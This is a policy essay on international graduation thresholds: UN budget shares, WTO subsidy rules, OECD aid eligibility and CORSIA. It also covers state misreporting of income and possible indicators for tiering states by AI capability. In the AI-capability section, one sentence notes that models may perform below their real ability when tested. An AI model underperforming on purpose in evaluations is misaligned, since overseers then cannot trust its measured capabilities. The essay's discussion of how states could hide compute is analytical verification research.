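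China paid about 1% of the budget in 2000 and pays 20.004% in 2025 to 2027, according to United Nations figures. Most of the increase came from economic growth, but China also seems to have crossed the line in the third step. Between the 2022–2024 scale and the committee's 2024 update, the number of countries with a discount fell only from 131 to 130, while their combined share of world income fell from 36% to 17%. No other country near the line is large enough to explain that drop. China therefore lost the discount for poorer countries and began helping to fund it, and no one had to decide whether China was still developing.

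The sums are small for a large economy. Members at the 0.001% floor each owed $31,509 in 2024, so a 20% share would have been about $630 million, or less than 0.004% of China's national income. Some other organisations also use the scale, including the World Health Organization. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reports that China's fee there was due to rise from $87.6 million in 2025 to $137.8 million in 2026. About $27 million of the rise came from China's new share and $23 million from a 20% increase for every member. China argued against the general increase, citing a sluggish world economy.

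Governments still negotiate the method, and the General Assembly sets the limits. In 2001 it cut the maximum share from 25% to 22%, which benefits only the United States, whose share would otherwise be about 25%. The committee also has some discretion over data. It used adjusted exchange rates for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela because market rates would have distorted their income figures.

Some members want to limit the discount to poorer countries, since 51 upper-middle-income countries receive about a third of the relief. Others defend the discount as it is and want a cap on increases for developing countries. Since 1997, the committee has discussed recalculating the scale every year, but many members prefer predictable bills. From 1986 to 1998, the method limited how much a country's share could change from one scale to the next. The Assembly phased out the limit because it created its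 own distortions.

The Assembly has kept the same basic method for nine scales in a row. It adopted the latest scale on 24 December 2024 by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024). It also asked the committee to review the method again. A member that falls two years behind on its payments can lose its vote in the Assembly.

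### India and the $1,000 line

The WTO's agreement on subsidies bans export subsidies, which are payments or tax breaks that a company gets only if it exports. Annex VII exempts the least developed countries and, in part (b), a list of other poor countries that includes India. A country on that list loses its exemption once its income per person has been above $1,000 in 1990 dollars (roughly $1,600 in 2015 prices) for three consecutive years. The WTO Secretariat does the calculation each year, and a country whose income falls back below the line regains the exemption.

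The agreement has a separate rule for single products. A developing country is "export competitive" in a product once it has supplied at least 3.25% of world trade in it for two years running. It must then phase out its export subsidies for that product, and an Annex VII country has eight years to do so.

In 2017 the Secretariat published figures showing that India had been above the income line in 2013, 2014 and 2015. The United States challenged India's export subsidies in March 2018, and *Leveling the Playing Field* (Dhingra and Meyer, 2021) links that decision to India's graduation. The complaint covered special economic zones, duty-free imports for exporters and the Merchandise Exports from India Scheme, among other programmes (Business Standard). The American government valued the subsidies at more than $7 billion a year.

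India accepted that it had graduated, but claimed eight years to end the subsidies. The agreement had given developing countries outside Annex VII eight years from 1 January 1995, when the WTO Agreement entered into force. India argued that a graduating country joins this group and gets its own eight years, which for India would have run from 2017 to 2025. *Panel report in India*, a summary by the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, reports that the panel found the period had ended on 1 January 2003 for everyone, including countries that graduated later. India therefore had no transition period.

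India's best argument, as Regulating for Globalization's *Developing Countries and Export Subsidies* (2019) explains, was that the agreement would be incoherent without a transition period for graduating countries. An Annex VII country that becomes a major exporter of one product has eight years to end its export subsidies for that product. On the panel's reading, a country that graduates as a whole must end all its export subsidies immediately. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *India-Export-Related Measures* (2019) defends the panel for applying the text that members had agreed to. I think the panel read the text correctly and India identified a real flaw in it. The drafters started the transition period on a fixed date rather than on the day a country graduated.

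The panel reported on 31 October 2019. It upheld most of the American claims and gave India between 90 and 180 days to withdraw the subsidies, according to The Express Tribune's *WTO panel rules India export subsidies illegal, upholds US case*. India appealed on 19 November. Three weeks later the American block on new judges left the Appellate Body unable to hear cases. The appeal was still undecided in June 2023, when the two governments agreed to drop this dispute and five others. The panel's ruling never became binding, so the question of the transition period is still legally open. But India had already replaced the merchandise scheme in 2021 with one that refunds taxes exporters have paid, which WTO rules allow in principle.

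### The list of aid recipients

The Development Assistance Committee, a group of donors within the OECD, keeps a list of the countries where spending counts as official aid. A country leaves the list after its income per person has been above the World Bank's high-income line for three consecutive years. The World Bank set that line at $13,935 in July 2025 and adjusts it only for inflation. The UN's threshold is the world average income per person, which rises as other countries grow richer, so a country has to grow faster than they do to cross it.

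*Any Change to ODA Eligibility Should Lower the Graduation Criteria* (Ritchie and Kenny, 2026) explains that the donors can postpone an exit only if they all agree. One objection is therefore enough to make a graduation go ahead. Consensus usually has the opposite effect, as at the WTO, where one objection is enough to stop a new graduation rule. Even so, the United Kingdom persuaded the other donors to pause the exit of Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean that was due to leave the list in 2026. The United Kingdom can therefore continue to count its support for Montserrat as aid.

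A country that leaves the list can still get cheap finance. Barbados is no longer on it, but in 2025 the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank committed $587 million to the country, about 7% of its GDP.

The donors are reviewing the exit rule in 2026 and may add criteria such as vulnerability, fragility or access to markets. Small island states have pressed for this, arguing that income does not show how much damage a hurricane could do. Ritchie and Kenny reply that nobody has a reliable measure of vulnerability. Some countries' ranks differ by more than 100 places between popular indices. Barbados ranks as less vulnerable than Greece and Latvia, which are donors, on the indices that cover all three countries.

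Ritchie and Kenny would instead measure income by what it buys in each country and set the threshold at $25,000. China, Mexico, Turkey and eleven other countries would lose eligibility, while Barbados and Nauru would regain it. Their measure tracks child mortality and schooling somewhat better than the present one. But statisticians fully update it only every few years, and the donors would have to choose a threshold themselves instead of borrowing the World Bank's. People who disagree about whether China belongs on the list would probably argue over where to set that threshold.

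### The aviation offset scheme

CORSIA, a scheme run by the UN's aviation agency (ICAO), makes airlines offset part of their emissions on international flights, mostly by buying carbon credits. Participation has been voluntary since the scheme began in 2021. Under ICAO's *Resolution A42-22*, a state must take part from 2027 to 2035 if it passes either of two tests:

- It had more than 0.5% of the world's international air traffic in 2018, measured in tonnes carried times kilometres flown.
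- It is among the largest states that together accounted for 90% of that traffic.

The second test can include a state that the first one misses. If the states above 0.5% of traffic together account for only 88%, the next largest must join until the total reaches 90%. Least developed countries, small island developing states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer.

The scheme covers a route only if the states at both ends take part. Each airline must offset a percentage of its emissions on those routes. That percentage currently depends on how far the whole industry's emissions exceed 85% of their 2019 level. Suppose this threshold is 510 million tonnes and the industry emits 600 million this year. The excess is 90 million tonnes, or 15% of the industry's emissions, so an airline that emits 10 million tonnes on covered routes must offset 1.5 million.

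According to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter July 2026* (2026), 134 states will take part in CORSIA from 2027, up from 130 volunteers in 2026. AeroXplorer's *The Airline Industry Has a $3 Billion Carbon Problem* lists China, India and Brazil among the new participants, so the change is bigger than the small increase in number suggests.

The formula sorts states only once, because it uses 2018 traffic for the whole period to 2035. A country that was below the threshold in 2018 can build a large airline hub by 2030 and remain exempt, unless the ICAO Assembly changes the rule. Governments also disputed the threshold itself. During the 2016 negotiations, a European proposal published by ECAC, the region's civil aviation body, would have exempted only states below 0.1% of traffic, compared with the 0.5% that ICAO adopted.

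Coverage is still in dispute. *CORSIA at a crossroads* (Barata, Ramirez and Piris-Cabezas, 2026) reports that the European Commission found participating states account for less than 70% of international aviation emissions. On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed extending the EU's own, stricter carbon market from 2029 to flights from Europe to airports within 5,000 kilometres of its central hub. The EU would narrow the market's scope again if, by July 2032, CORSIA had become stricter and its members accounted for more than 70% of emissions. ICAO objects that airlines could pay twice for the same emissions, although the Commission would deduct their CORSIA costs. The airlines' association expects coverage of about 85% from 2027, according to Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026). If that is right, the formula will soon bring in enough states to meet the EU's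 70% condition, and the remaining dispute will be over how strict the scheme is.

Nobody yet knows how well the compulsory phase will work. China entered reservations to earlier ICAO resolutions on CORSIA but offered in October 2025 to narrow them, according to the industry report *ICAO Assembly/42* (ATAG, 2025). Each country enforces the rules itself, and the United States might leave, according to a column in the Taipei Times.

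### How the four formulas compare

| Formula | Who computes the number | What a state can contest | What crossing the line means |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale | UN statisticians and an expert committee | Its data and exchange rate, and the method before each new scale | It loses a discount and pays about 14% extra |
| WTO export subsidies | The WTO Secretariat | The transition period, before WTO judges | It must end all export subsidies |
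| OECD aid list | The World Bank | Very little, unless a donor takes up its case | Help it receives no longer counts as aid |
| CORSIA | ICAO, from 2018 traffic | Its own compliance, through a reservation | Airlines must offset emissions on most of its routes |

In all four cases someone other than the state calculates the number, and a state that objects usually has to dispute something else. India did not dispute its income figure, and at the World Health Organization, China objected to the size of the budget. IDA's income cutoff also uses outside figures, but crossing it only starts a discussion about graduation.

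### Do states accept formulas only when little is at stake?

The UN scale supports this idea. Contributions are tiny relative to national income, and most changes are gradual. Members have also tolerated the jump at the world average for decades, which suggests that they will accept a jump if it costs them little. The OECD list is weak evidence either way, because the countries that leave it never had to agree to the rule.

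Gradual change does not seem to be enough to get governments to adopt a formula when a lot of money is involved. The multi-stage climate proposals would have increased countries' duties in steps, and governments never adopted them. The WTO formula, by contrast, was abrupt and, for India's exporters, expensive, yet India had accepted it in 1994.

India's income then was about a third of the threshold, and India took about two decades to cross it. A state's distance from the threshold may therefore matter as much as the cost of crossing it. The four tests that the United States proposed at the WTO in 2019 would have applied to about thirty members on the day of adoption, and those members could block them. The nuclear small quantities protocol also fits this explanation, since most states that sign one have no plans for a reactor. ICAO had to include countries that were already large, and it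 gave them just over ten years after the agreement before coverage of their flights became compulsory.

Four formulas are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of distance, and the sample leaves out any formula that governments rejected. But if distance matters, an AI threshold will be hard to agree on. The United States and China would be close to any useful threshold or already past it, and a delay of ten years would make the rule pointless.

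## Do states understate their development to avoid graduating?

Some states probably do, but not often. The best evidence of understatement concerns countries that depend heavily on aid and have incomes near the World Bank's cutoff for cheap loans, and it appears in early income figures but not in revised ones. Many governments exaggerate their growth instead. A state that wants to avoid graduating can also ask openly for more time, which is much safer than falsifying its accounts.

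### When a false figure pays

Suppose a state loses a benefit, B, once its reported income passes a threshold. It can keep B by falsely reporting a figure just below the threshold, but if it is caught, it loses C, perhaps by having to repay loans and losing lenders' trust. If the chance of detection is p and the government cares only about the money, it gains by misreporting whenever B > p × C.

In the earlier example, cheap loans worth $50 per person a year end when income reaches $1,000 per person. For a country of 10 million people with a true income of $1,010 per person, B is $500 million. If detection would cost the country $2 billion, understating its income pays if the chance of detection is below 25%. The government has to hide only about 1% of the country's income, and honest errors are often much larger. For example, the revision of Namibia's population lowered its income per person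 by 12.9%, according to the World Bank.

Phasing out the benefit as income rises removes most of this incentive. For example, the benefit could shrink by five cents for every dollar of income above $1,000, reaching zero at $2,000.

| True income | Reported income | Share hidden | Gain with a notch | Gain with a slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,010 | $999 | 1% | $500 million | $5 million |
| $1,200 | $999 | 17% | $500 million | $100 million |
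| $1,500 | $1,300 | 13% | Nothing | $100 million |

With the slope, the 1% lie is worth telling only if the chance of detection is below 0.25%. The slope gives richer countries a new reason to cheat, but they have to hide a lot of income to gain much, and outsiders are more likely to notice that much missing.

A persistence test can make cheating easier. If a country graduates only after three consecutive years above the line, one false figure every third year keeps it in the lower tier. A three-year average, which the UN uses for its list of least developed countries, does not have this weakness.

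Growth makes the lie harder to sustain. If the country in the example grows by 4% a year, its true income after five years is about $1,230, and its government has to hide nearly a fifth of it. A false figure therefore delays graduation by a few years at most, unless the country stagnates.

### Safer ways to avoid graduating

A government could keep the true figure down by holding back growth. In the example, though, a country that grows past the line from $990 recovers its loss once its income passes $1,040, which takes less than a year at 4% growth. A finance ministry may see this differently, because it receives all the aid but only the taxes on the extra income. Still, the Center for Global Development reports no evidence that growth slows as countries approach $1,005 or $12,235 per person, then the World Bank's limits for low and high income. Neither figure is the IDA cutoff, so this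 is only indirect evidence about countries that might lose cheap loans.

States more often lobby to change the criterion than understate their development. Small island states, for example, want the OECD's donors to consider more than income. Lobbying does not require lying, and if it succeeds, it protects a state permanently.

Countries can also ask for delay. After the UN's 2024 review, its Economic and Social Council put off decisions on Djibouti, Kiribati and Tuvalu, and the General Assembly gave Cambodia and Senegal five years to prepare instead of the usual three, according to the UN's *Previous Triennial Reviews and Graduation Decisions*. Bangladesh won three more years in 2026 although it was far past the graduation thresholds. Since a government can get years of delay by asking, it has little reason to risk a scandal by manipulating its statistics.

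### Tests at the World Bank's thresholds

If governments understate national income to stay eligible for IDA, unusually many countries should fall just below the income cutoff and unusually few just above it. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, looked for this pattern in two sets of income figures. One was the World Bank's current database, which contains many later revisions. The other came from back issues of the printed World Bank Atlas, whose figures were much closer to those available at the time.

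The older figures showed signs of understatement, but only among countries that depended on aid. The current figures showed none, so later revisions seem to have removed most or all of the bias. The result held up in various statistical models but was somewhat sensitive to dropping individual countries, so a handful of governments may account for much of it. The method cannot show who lowered a figure, or whether anyone did so deliberately.

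Biased data can affect which countries get help even if the bias later disappears. The World Bank keeps a country in the same income group for the whole fiscal year, even if it revises the country's income figure during that year. The Montreal Protocol's rule against reclassifying countries on corrected data has a similar drawback, because a country can still benefit from a false first report.

Knack, Xu and Zou, in *Interactions Among Donors' Aid Allocations* (2014), found no evidence of manipulation. An earlier draft of their paper describes the test, which used 1,895 yearly income figures for 95 countries from 1987 to 2010. The number of observations just below the cutoff differed from the number just above it, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The draft describes this difference as the opposite of what manipulation would produce. But it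 reports fewer observations just above the cutoff than just below it, as would be expected if states were manipulating their figures. The test is therefore somewhat less reassuring than the draft suggests.

The two studies do not really conflict. Knack and colleagues took their income figures from the World Bank's revised database, in which Kerner and colleagues also found no sign of understatement. They also pooled all the countries that had been eligible for IDA, which could easily hide cheating by a few aid-dependent governments.

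Knack and colleagues did find a motive for cheating. Crossing the cutoff reduced a country's total aid by about 20%, after allowing for income and other influences. The 59% fall that Galiani and colleagues found was in aid as a share of national income. Governments may not have known how strongly other donors reacted to the cutoff, which would have weakened their motive. Knack and colleagues concluded that graduation from IDA should be even more gradual.

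A test at a higher threshold also found no manipulation. In *International Institutions and Political Liberalization*, Carnegie and Samii examined the income level at which the World Bank starts to discuss ending a country's access to ordinary IBRD loans, and found no cluster of countries just below it. Their appendix reports the formal test's p-value as 0.47 in the graph and above 0.90 in the caption, but neither suggests manipulation. Countries have less to lose at this threshold than at the IDA cutoff, because IBRD loans are close to market terms.

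### Governments that exaggerate their growth

A government that understates its country's income also has to tell its citizens that the economy is doing badly, and many governments prefer to exaggerate. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official GDP growth figures with the brightness of countries at night, which satellites measure and governments cannot easily fake. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary.

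When night-time light grows by the same amount in a democracy and an autocracy, the autocracy tends to report more economic growth. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% becomes 2.7% in the official figures. Economies can grow in ways that satellites do not detect, but Martinez found that economic structure and level of development did not explain the gap, and that it was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate.

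An earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, from April 2018, found that among countries that started out eligible for IDA, the gap between autocracies and democracies appeared only after a country's income had passed the cutoff. One explanation is that, below the cutoff, governments' wish to keep cheap loans cancelled out their wish to boast. Another is that aid brings foreign economists who examine the accounts, so governments exaggerate less while they receive it. Either way, the result shows less exaggeration below the cutoff, not understatement.

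The 2018 version also found that the exaggeration was concentrated in investment and government spending, for which statisticians rely on the government's own figures. It did not appear in exports and imports, which trading partners also record, or in private consumption, which household surveys can check. It was also absent in countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's stricter standard for publishing data. Unlike the understatement that Kerner and colleagues found, the exaggeration persisted after governments revised their figures.

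### China's objection to a larger economy

In 2014 China objected to a figure that made its economy look larger. The figure came from the International Comparison Program, which the World Bank coordinates and which collects prices around the world to work out what each currency buys at home. Things like haircuts cost less in Beijing than in New York, so China's economy looks larger by this measure, called purchasing power parity, than at market exchange rates.

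The 2011 results put China's economy at 87% of the size of America's, 15% bigger than the previous estimate, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *China Rejects Report It May Soon Be No. 1 Economy*. On that basis China would overtake the United States in 2014, although its economy would still be only about 60% as large at market exchange rates. Anderlini and Pilling reported in the Financial Times that China had fought for a year to undermine the figures, according to people who helped compile them. The published report noted that China's statistics bureau had reservations about the method and did not endorse the results as official statistics.

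The head of the bureau, Ma Jiantang, argued in January 2015 that the method might have underestimated Chinese prices and so overestimated output. He added that China was still a developing country with a low income per person, as Millennium Post's *China denies it is largest economy on PPP terms* reports. When the next full round put China's economy at 100.5% of America's in 2017, the National Bureau of Statistics of China again denied that the results were official statistics and stated in its *Accomplishment of the International Comparison Program 2017* that China "remains the largest developing country".

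The technical objection had some basis, because the measure was unstable. The previous round, for 2005, had cut estimates of China's economy by about 40%, and the 2011 round reversed most of that cut. But the bureau's repeated references to developing-country status suggest that it also worried about how others would use the figure. Quartz's *China says it never claimed to be the world's largest economy* suggested at the time that being the biggest "comes with expectations".

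No obvious benefit to China depended on the result. IDA's cutoff and the UN budget formula both use exchange rates, and China had stopped borrowing from IDA in 1999. A larger figure could have supported its claim to more votes at the International Monetary Fund, whose formula gives some weight to purchasing power. China was probably protecting its general position as a developing country. It disputed the method, but no one has shown that it submitted false prices.

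China's official growth figures may be too high. By Martinez's corrected figures in the 2018 version, China's economy in 2008 was about 2.5 times its 1992 size, compared with more than 3.3 times in the official data. Other economists dispute that China exaggerates its growth. If Martinez is right, the government overstated its growth while resisting a measure that made its economy look large, presumably because the two figures mattered to different audiences.

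### Countries that refused the lower label

Ghana, Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe once met the criteria for the UN's list of least developed countries but declined to join it, according to Wikipedia's *Least developed countries*. All three questioned the UN's data, which made them look poor enough to qualify, even though joining would have brought trade preferences and other help.

They lost less by refusing than it might seem, because it did not affect their access to IDA's loans. They may also have disliked the label itself, which could discourage investors and embarrass a government at home. In 2010 Ghana went further and made an update to its national accounts that a government determined to look poor would have put off. The update raised its estimated GDP by about 60% and moved it into the World Bank's lower-middle-income class.

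Some richer countries seem to want to graduate too. Carnegie and Samii found that countries just above the World Bank's higher threshold became more democratic over the next year or two than countries just below it. They think governments reformed in order to graduate. The evidence is suggestive at best, because their one-year comparison uses about 60 observations or fewer, depending on the measure of democracy, and the effect was weaker after three years.

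### Where understatement is most likely

Few states appear to deliberately understate their income, though the tests would miss a few small lies. The motive is strongest when a country depends on aid and would lose much of it on crossing a single threshold. Weak statistics make understatement easier to hide, because a false figure can pass for an ordinary error.

Cheating on income is rare, which may also be because the World Bank's country economists review and clear the income estimates it uses to classify countries. Governments have more freedom with figures that only they can see. Greece admitted in 2004 that its budget deficits had been above the limit for joining the euro when it qualified. African governments also seem to have left more of their Chinese loans out of their reports to the World Bank as their debts approached the Bank's limits, but not while the International Monetary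 Fund was lending to them and examining their accounts. National income shows up in trade records, surveys and satellite images, but a secret loan or an unreleased AI model may leave very little evidence.

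## What could place a state in an AI tier, and how soon would the threshold be out of date?

In January 2025 the United States used lists to put every country in one of three AI tiers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Diffusion Rule, eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, had a quota.

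The quota was 50,000 chips per country, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. A government could double it by signing an agreement with the United States, and a company could avoid it by meeting American security standards and qualifying as a "validated end user". However much income or computing power a country had, it could join the allies' tier only by persuading the United States to rewrite the list.

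The rule hardly took effect. On 12 May 2025, three days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the department told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. The United States then decided access to chips country by country. It announced chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that May, and in December President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved buyers in China. By November 2026 the United States was tightening controls again. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter article, describes moves made at the same time against chips smuggled into China, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones.

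As with tariff preferences, the country that controlled the benefit sorted states without needing anyone's consent. An international agreement would need an indicator that its parties could check. The main candidates are the computing capacity on a state's territory, the chips it makes, its largest training run, and the measured ability of its best model.

### Computing capacity on a state's territory

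*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 machines, put about 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China. The figures come from public data, so they probably miss machines whose owners publish little.

For single sites, the best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 81,000 H100-equivalents. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts this at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which implies that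 Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million.

Horinger is only 7% the size of Colossus 2, but its chips can still perform up to 1.6 × 10^20 low-precision operations a second. At a third of that speed, a plausible rate for training, they would reach California's line of 10^26 operations in about 22 days. A capacity threshold high enough to exclude Horinger would therefore miss a site that can train a model over that line in a month.

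Outsiders can observe large sites fairly well because chips produce heat. Epoch AI estimates a building's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It judged that Horinger's first building was running in June 2025 because some cooling tower fans had the coloured smears that moving objects leave in these images. By August 2026 it had counted two more working buildings and estimated that capacity had grown fourfold.

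A government could exploit the fact that satellite images don't show how many racks in a building hold chips. Epoch AI's estimates assume a reported occupancy rate of about 76%, but if every rack were full, the same buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents. A state could also spread its chips over many small sites that look like ordinary data centres.

The larger problem is that a chip's location does not show who uses it. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, estimates that China can remotely use foreign computing power equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's computing power. If a data centre in Malaysia rents its chips to a Chinese developer, a territorial rule would move Malaysia towards the upper tier. Counting chips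 by user would be fairer, but it would require cloud companies to identify their customers and report who they are. ChinaTalk argues that without such a scheme, even the American government cannot know how China uses computing power.

A capacity threshold would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at the same rate, the largest site by then will have about 5 million, and Horinger's capacity will have fallen from 7% of the largest site's to about 3%. China would then have risen above a fixed threshold but fallen below one set as a share of the largest site's capacity. The drafters would have to choose between the two kinds of threshold, because a state can fall further behind the leaders while becoming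 quite capable of causing harm.

### Chip production

Chips take time to install and use, so production figures give the longest warning. Huawei makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia, and Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Other American designers add to the gap. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

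Western companies' sales can be estimated from their accounts, but Chinese production is harder to see, and estimates of it differ. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. That implies a much wider gap than Somala and Bye estimate, though the two may be comparing different years. One way to check such estimates is to track the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need and few companies make. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories increase production. That growth would also make the check less useful, because outsiders can track imported memory more easily than memory made in China for its own use.

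It is also unclear which state a chip should count toward. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, with memory largely from South Korea. Counting chips by factory location would put Taiwan in the top tier, although it has no leading AI developer, while counting them by the designer's headquarters would leave out every country that buys them. Imported chips add to a country's computing power without changing its production figure. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

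### The largest training run

Training compute is closer to what worries regulators, but outsiders can't measure it directly. They can estimate it when a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of text it learned from, by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) used for each piece of text, and then by the number of pieces. The Chinese company DeepSeek published both figures for its V3 model, released in December 2024. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion pieces of text, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. One of China's best models at the time was therefore well below both the EU's threshold and California's.

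Most leading developers no longer publish these figures, so there is no reliable current ranking of countries by their largest training run. Outside estimates can be badly wrong. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that people generally overestimate the computing power used to train its Claude models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Schwab and colleagues relied on outside estimates to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Using such estimates does little harm in a research paper, but a government that faced new duties because of one would dispute it, possibly with good reason.

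A state could report a lower figure for computing power by choosing what to count. Developers now use a lot of computing power before the main training run, when older models write training material, and after it, for further training. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but a treaty that counted only the main run would let states leave out the rest. A company can also train its model in one country and have its headquarters in another.

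The count excludes downloaded models. Some developers publish their models' "weights", the internal numbers set by training, and anyone with suitable chips can then run the model. A state that has done no training runs can therefore have a highly capable model within hours.

### The best model's measured ability

Testing models avoids the question of how a developer built them. A single test is a poor indicator, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) therefore combines many tests into one scale. Its method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best explain all the scores. If model A has scores only on an easy test and model B only on a hard one, they can be compared through a third model that has scores on both. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities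 Index.

Two American models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead the index. Parekh says the American lead over China has grown from between three and six months to nine. It is not always clear which country a model belongs to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google DeepMind under the United Kingdom, where it is headquartered, although its parent company is American. By that classification, Gemini 3 Pro made Britain one of the world's leading AI powers in November 2025, but classifying by parent company would credit the model to the United States.

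Scores are also imprecise. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an uncertainty range from about 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI has measured progress among leading models at about 16.6 points a year, so that range equals five months of progress. Epoch AI also adopted a new statistical model for the index in November 2026, and such a revision can change a country's score even if its AI models stay the same.

Anyone with access can test a released model, but the most capable models may be unreleased. Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A state could stay in the lower tier for months by keeping its best model private.

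Scores also depend on test conditions. Britain's AI Security Institute found that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test raised their measured ability and changed how fast the frontier appeared to be advancing (*More compute, more capability*). A government could therefore limit computing power in its tests and honestly report a low score. Models may also perform below their real ability when tested. And, like the training figure, a score for the best domestic model doesn't account for foreign models that a country has downloaded or rents.

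### How quickly a compute threshold drifts

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the study by Ho and colleagues, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26 ÷ 6^*t* FLOP after *t* years. The middle column uses half that rate, in case the estimate is too high.

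| Years from now | If efficiency triples each year | If it improves sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^21 |

If reviews took place every three years, as the UN's do, a compute threshold of 10^26 set at one review would be more than 200 times too high by the next. A country leaves the UN's list of least developed countries about six years after it first meets the criteria. On that timetable, if a state met the compute threshold on the day it was set, the threshold would be almost 50,000 times too high when the state's duties began, or more than 700 times too high at the slower rate.

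Verification also gets harder. Ten thousand chips that need four months to perform 10^26 FLOP could perform 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP in about 13 hours. A hundred of those chips could do it in under two months, and satellites would not detect so few.

The six-year figure is probably too low, because many improvements work mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. In his example, a new design reduces the compute needed by only about a tenth at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A sixfold yearly gain at the frontier therefore doesn't mean that a small laboratory gains as much. On the other hand, McCandlish expects efficiency to improve faster as AI does more of the research.

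Anthropic's recent models show that one law's compute threshold is already out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Kaplan also thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run. If so, a state could host a world-leading developer indefinitely without crossing the threshold.

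The computing power used to train the most notable models grew by about 4.1 times a year from 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, so more developers pass any fixed compute threshold over time. Lowering the threshold as well would bring in many models that were impressive three years ago but are ordinary now. That is the right result if the concern is what a model can do, since a dangerous model remains dangerous after a newer one overtakes it, but not if the upper tier is meant to contain only the leaders.

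### How the EU and California update theirs

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results, the size of its training data or its number of business users. The rules can therefore still cover a capable model trained with less compute, but only if someone notices it.

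The Commission can also amend the figure itself, for reasons the Act lists as including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. This is much faster than passing a new law, but the Commission has to decide to act, and the 10^25 figure appears not to have changed since the Act came into force in 2024. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use a separate, lower figure of 10^23 FLOP as a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose at all.

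California's Senate Bill 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes, which only the legislature can make. According to 机器之心, both this law and New York's RAISE Act still used a threshold of 10^26 training operations in December 2026.

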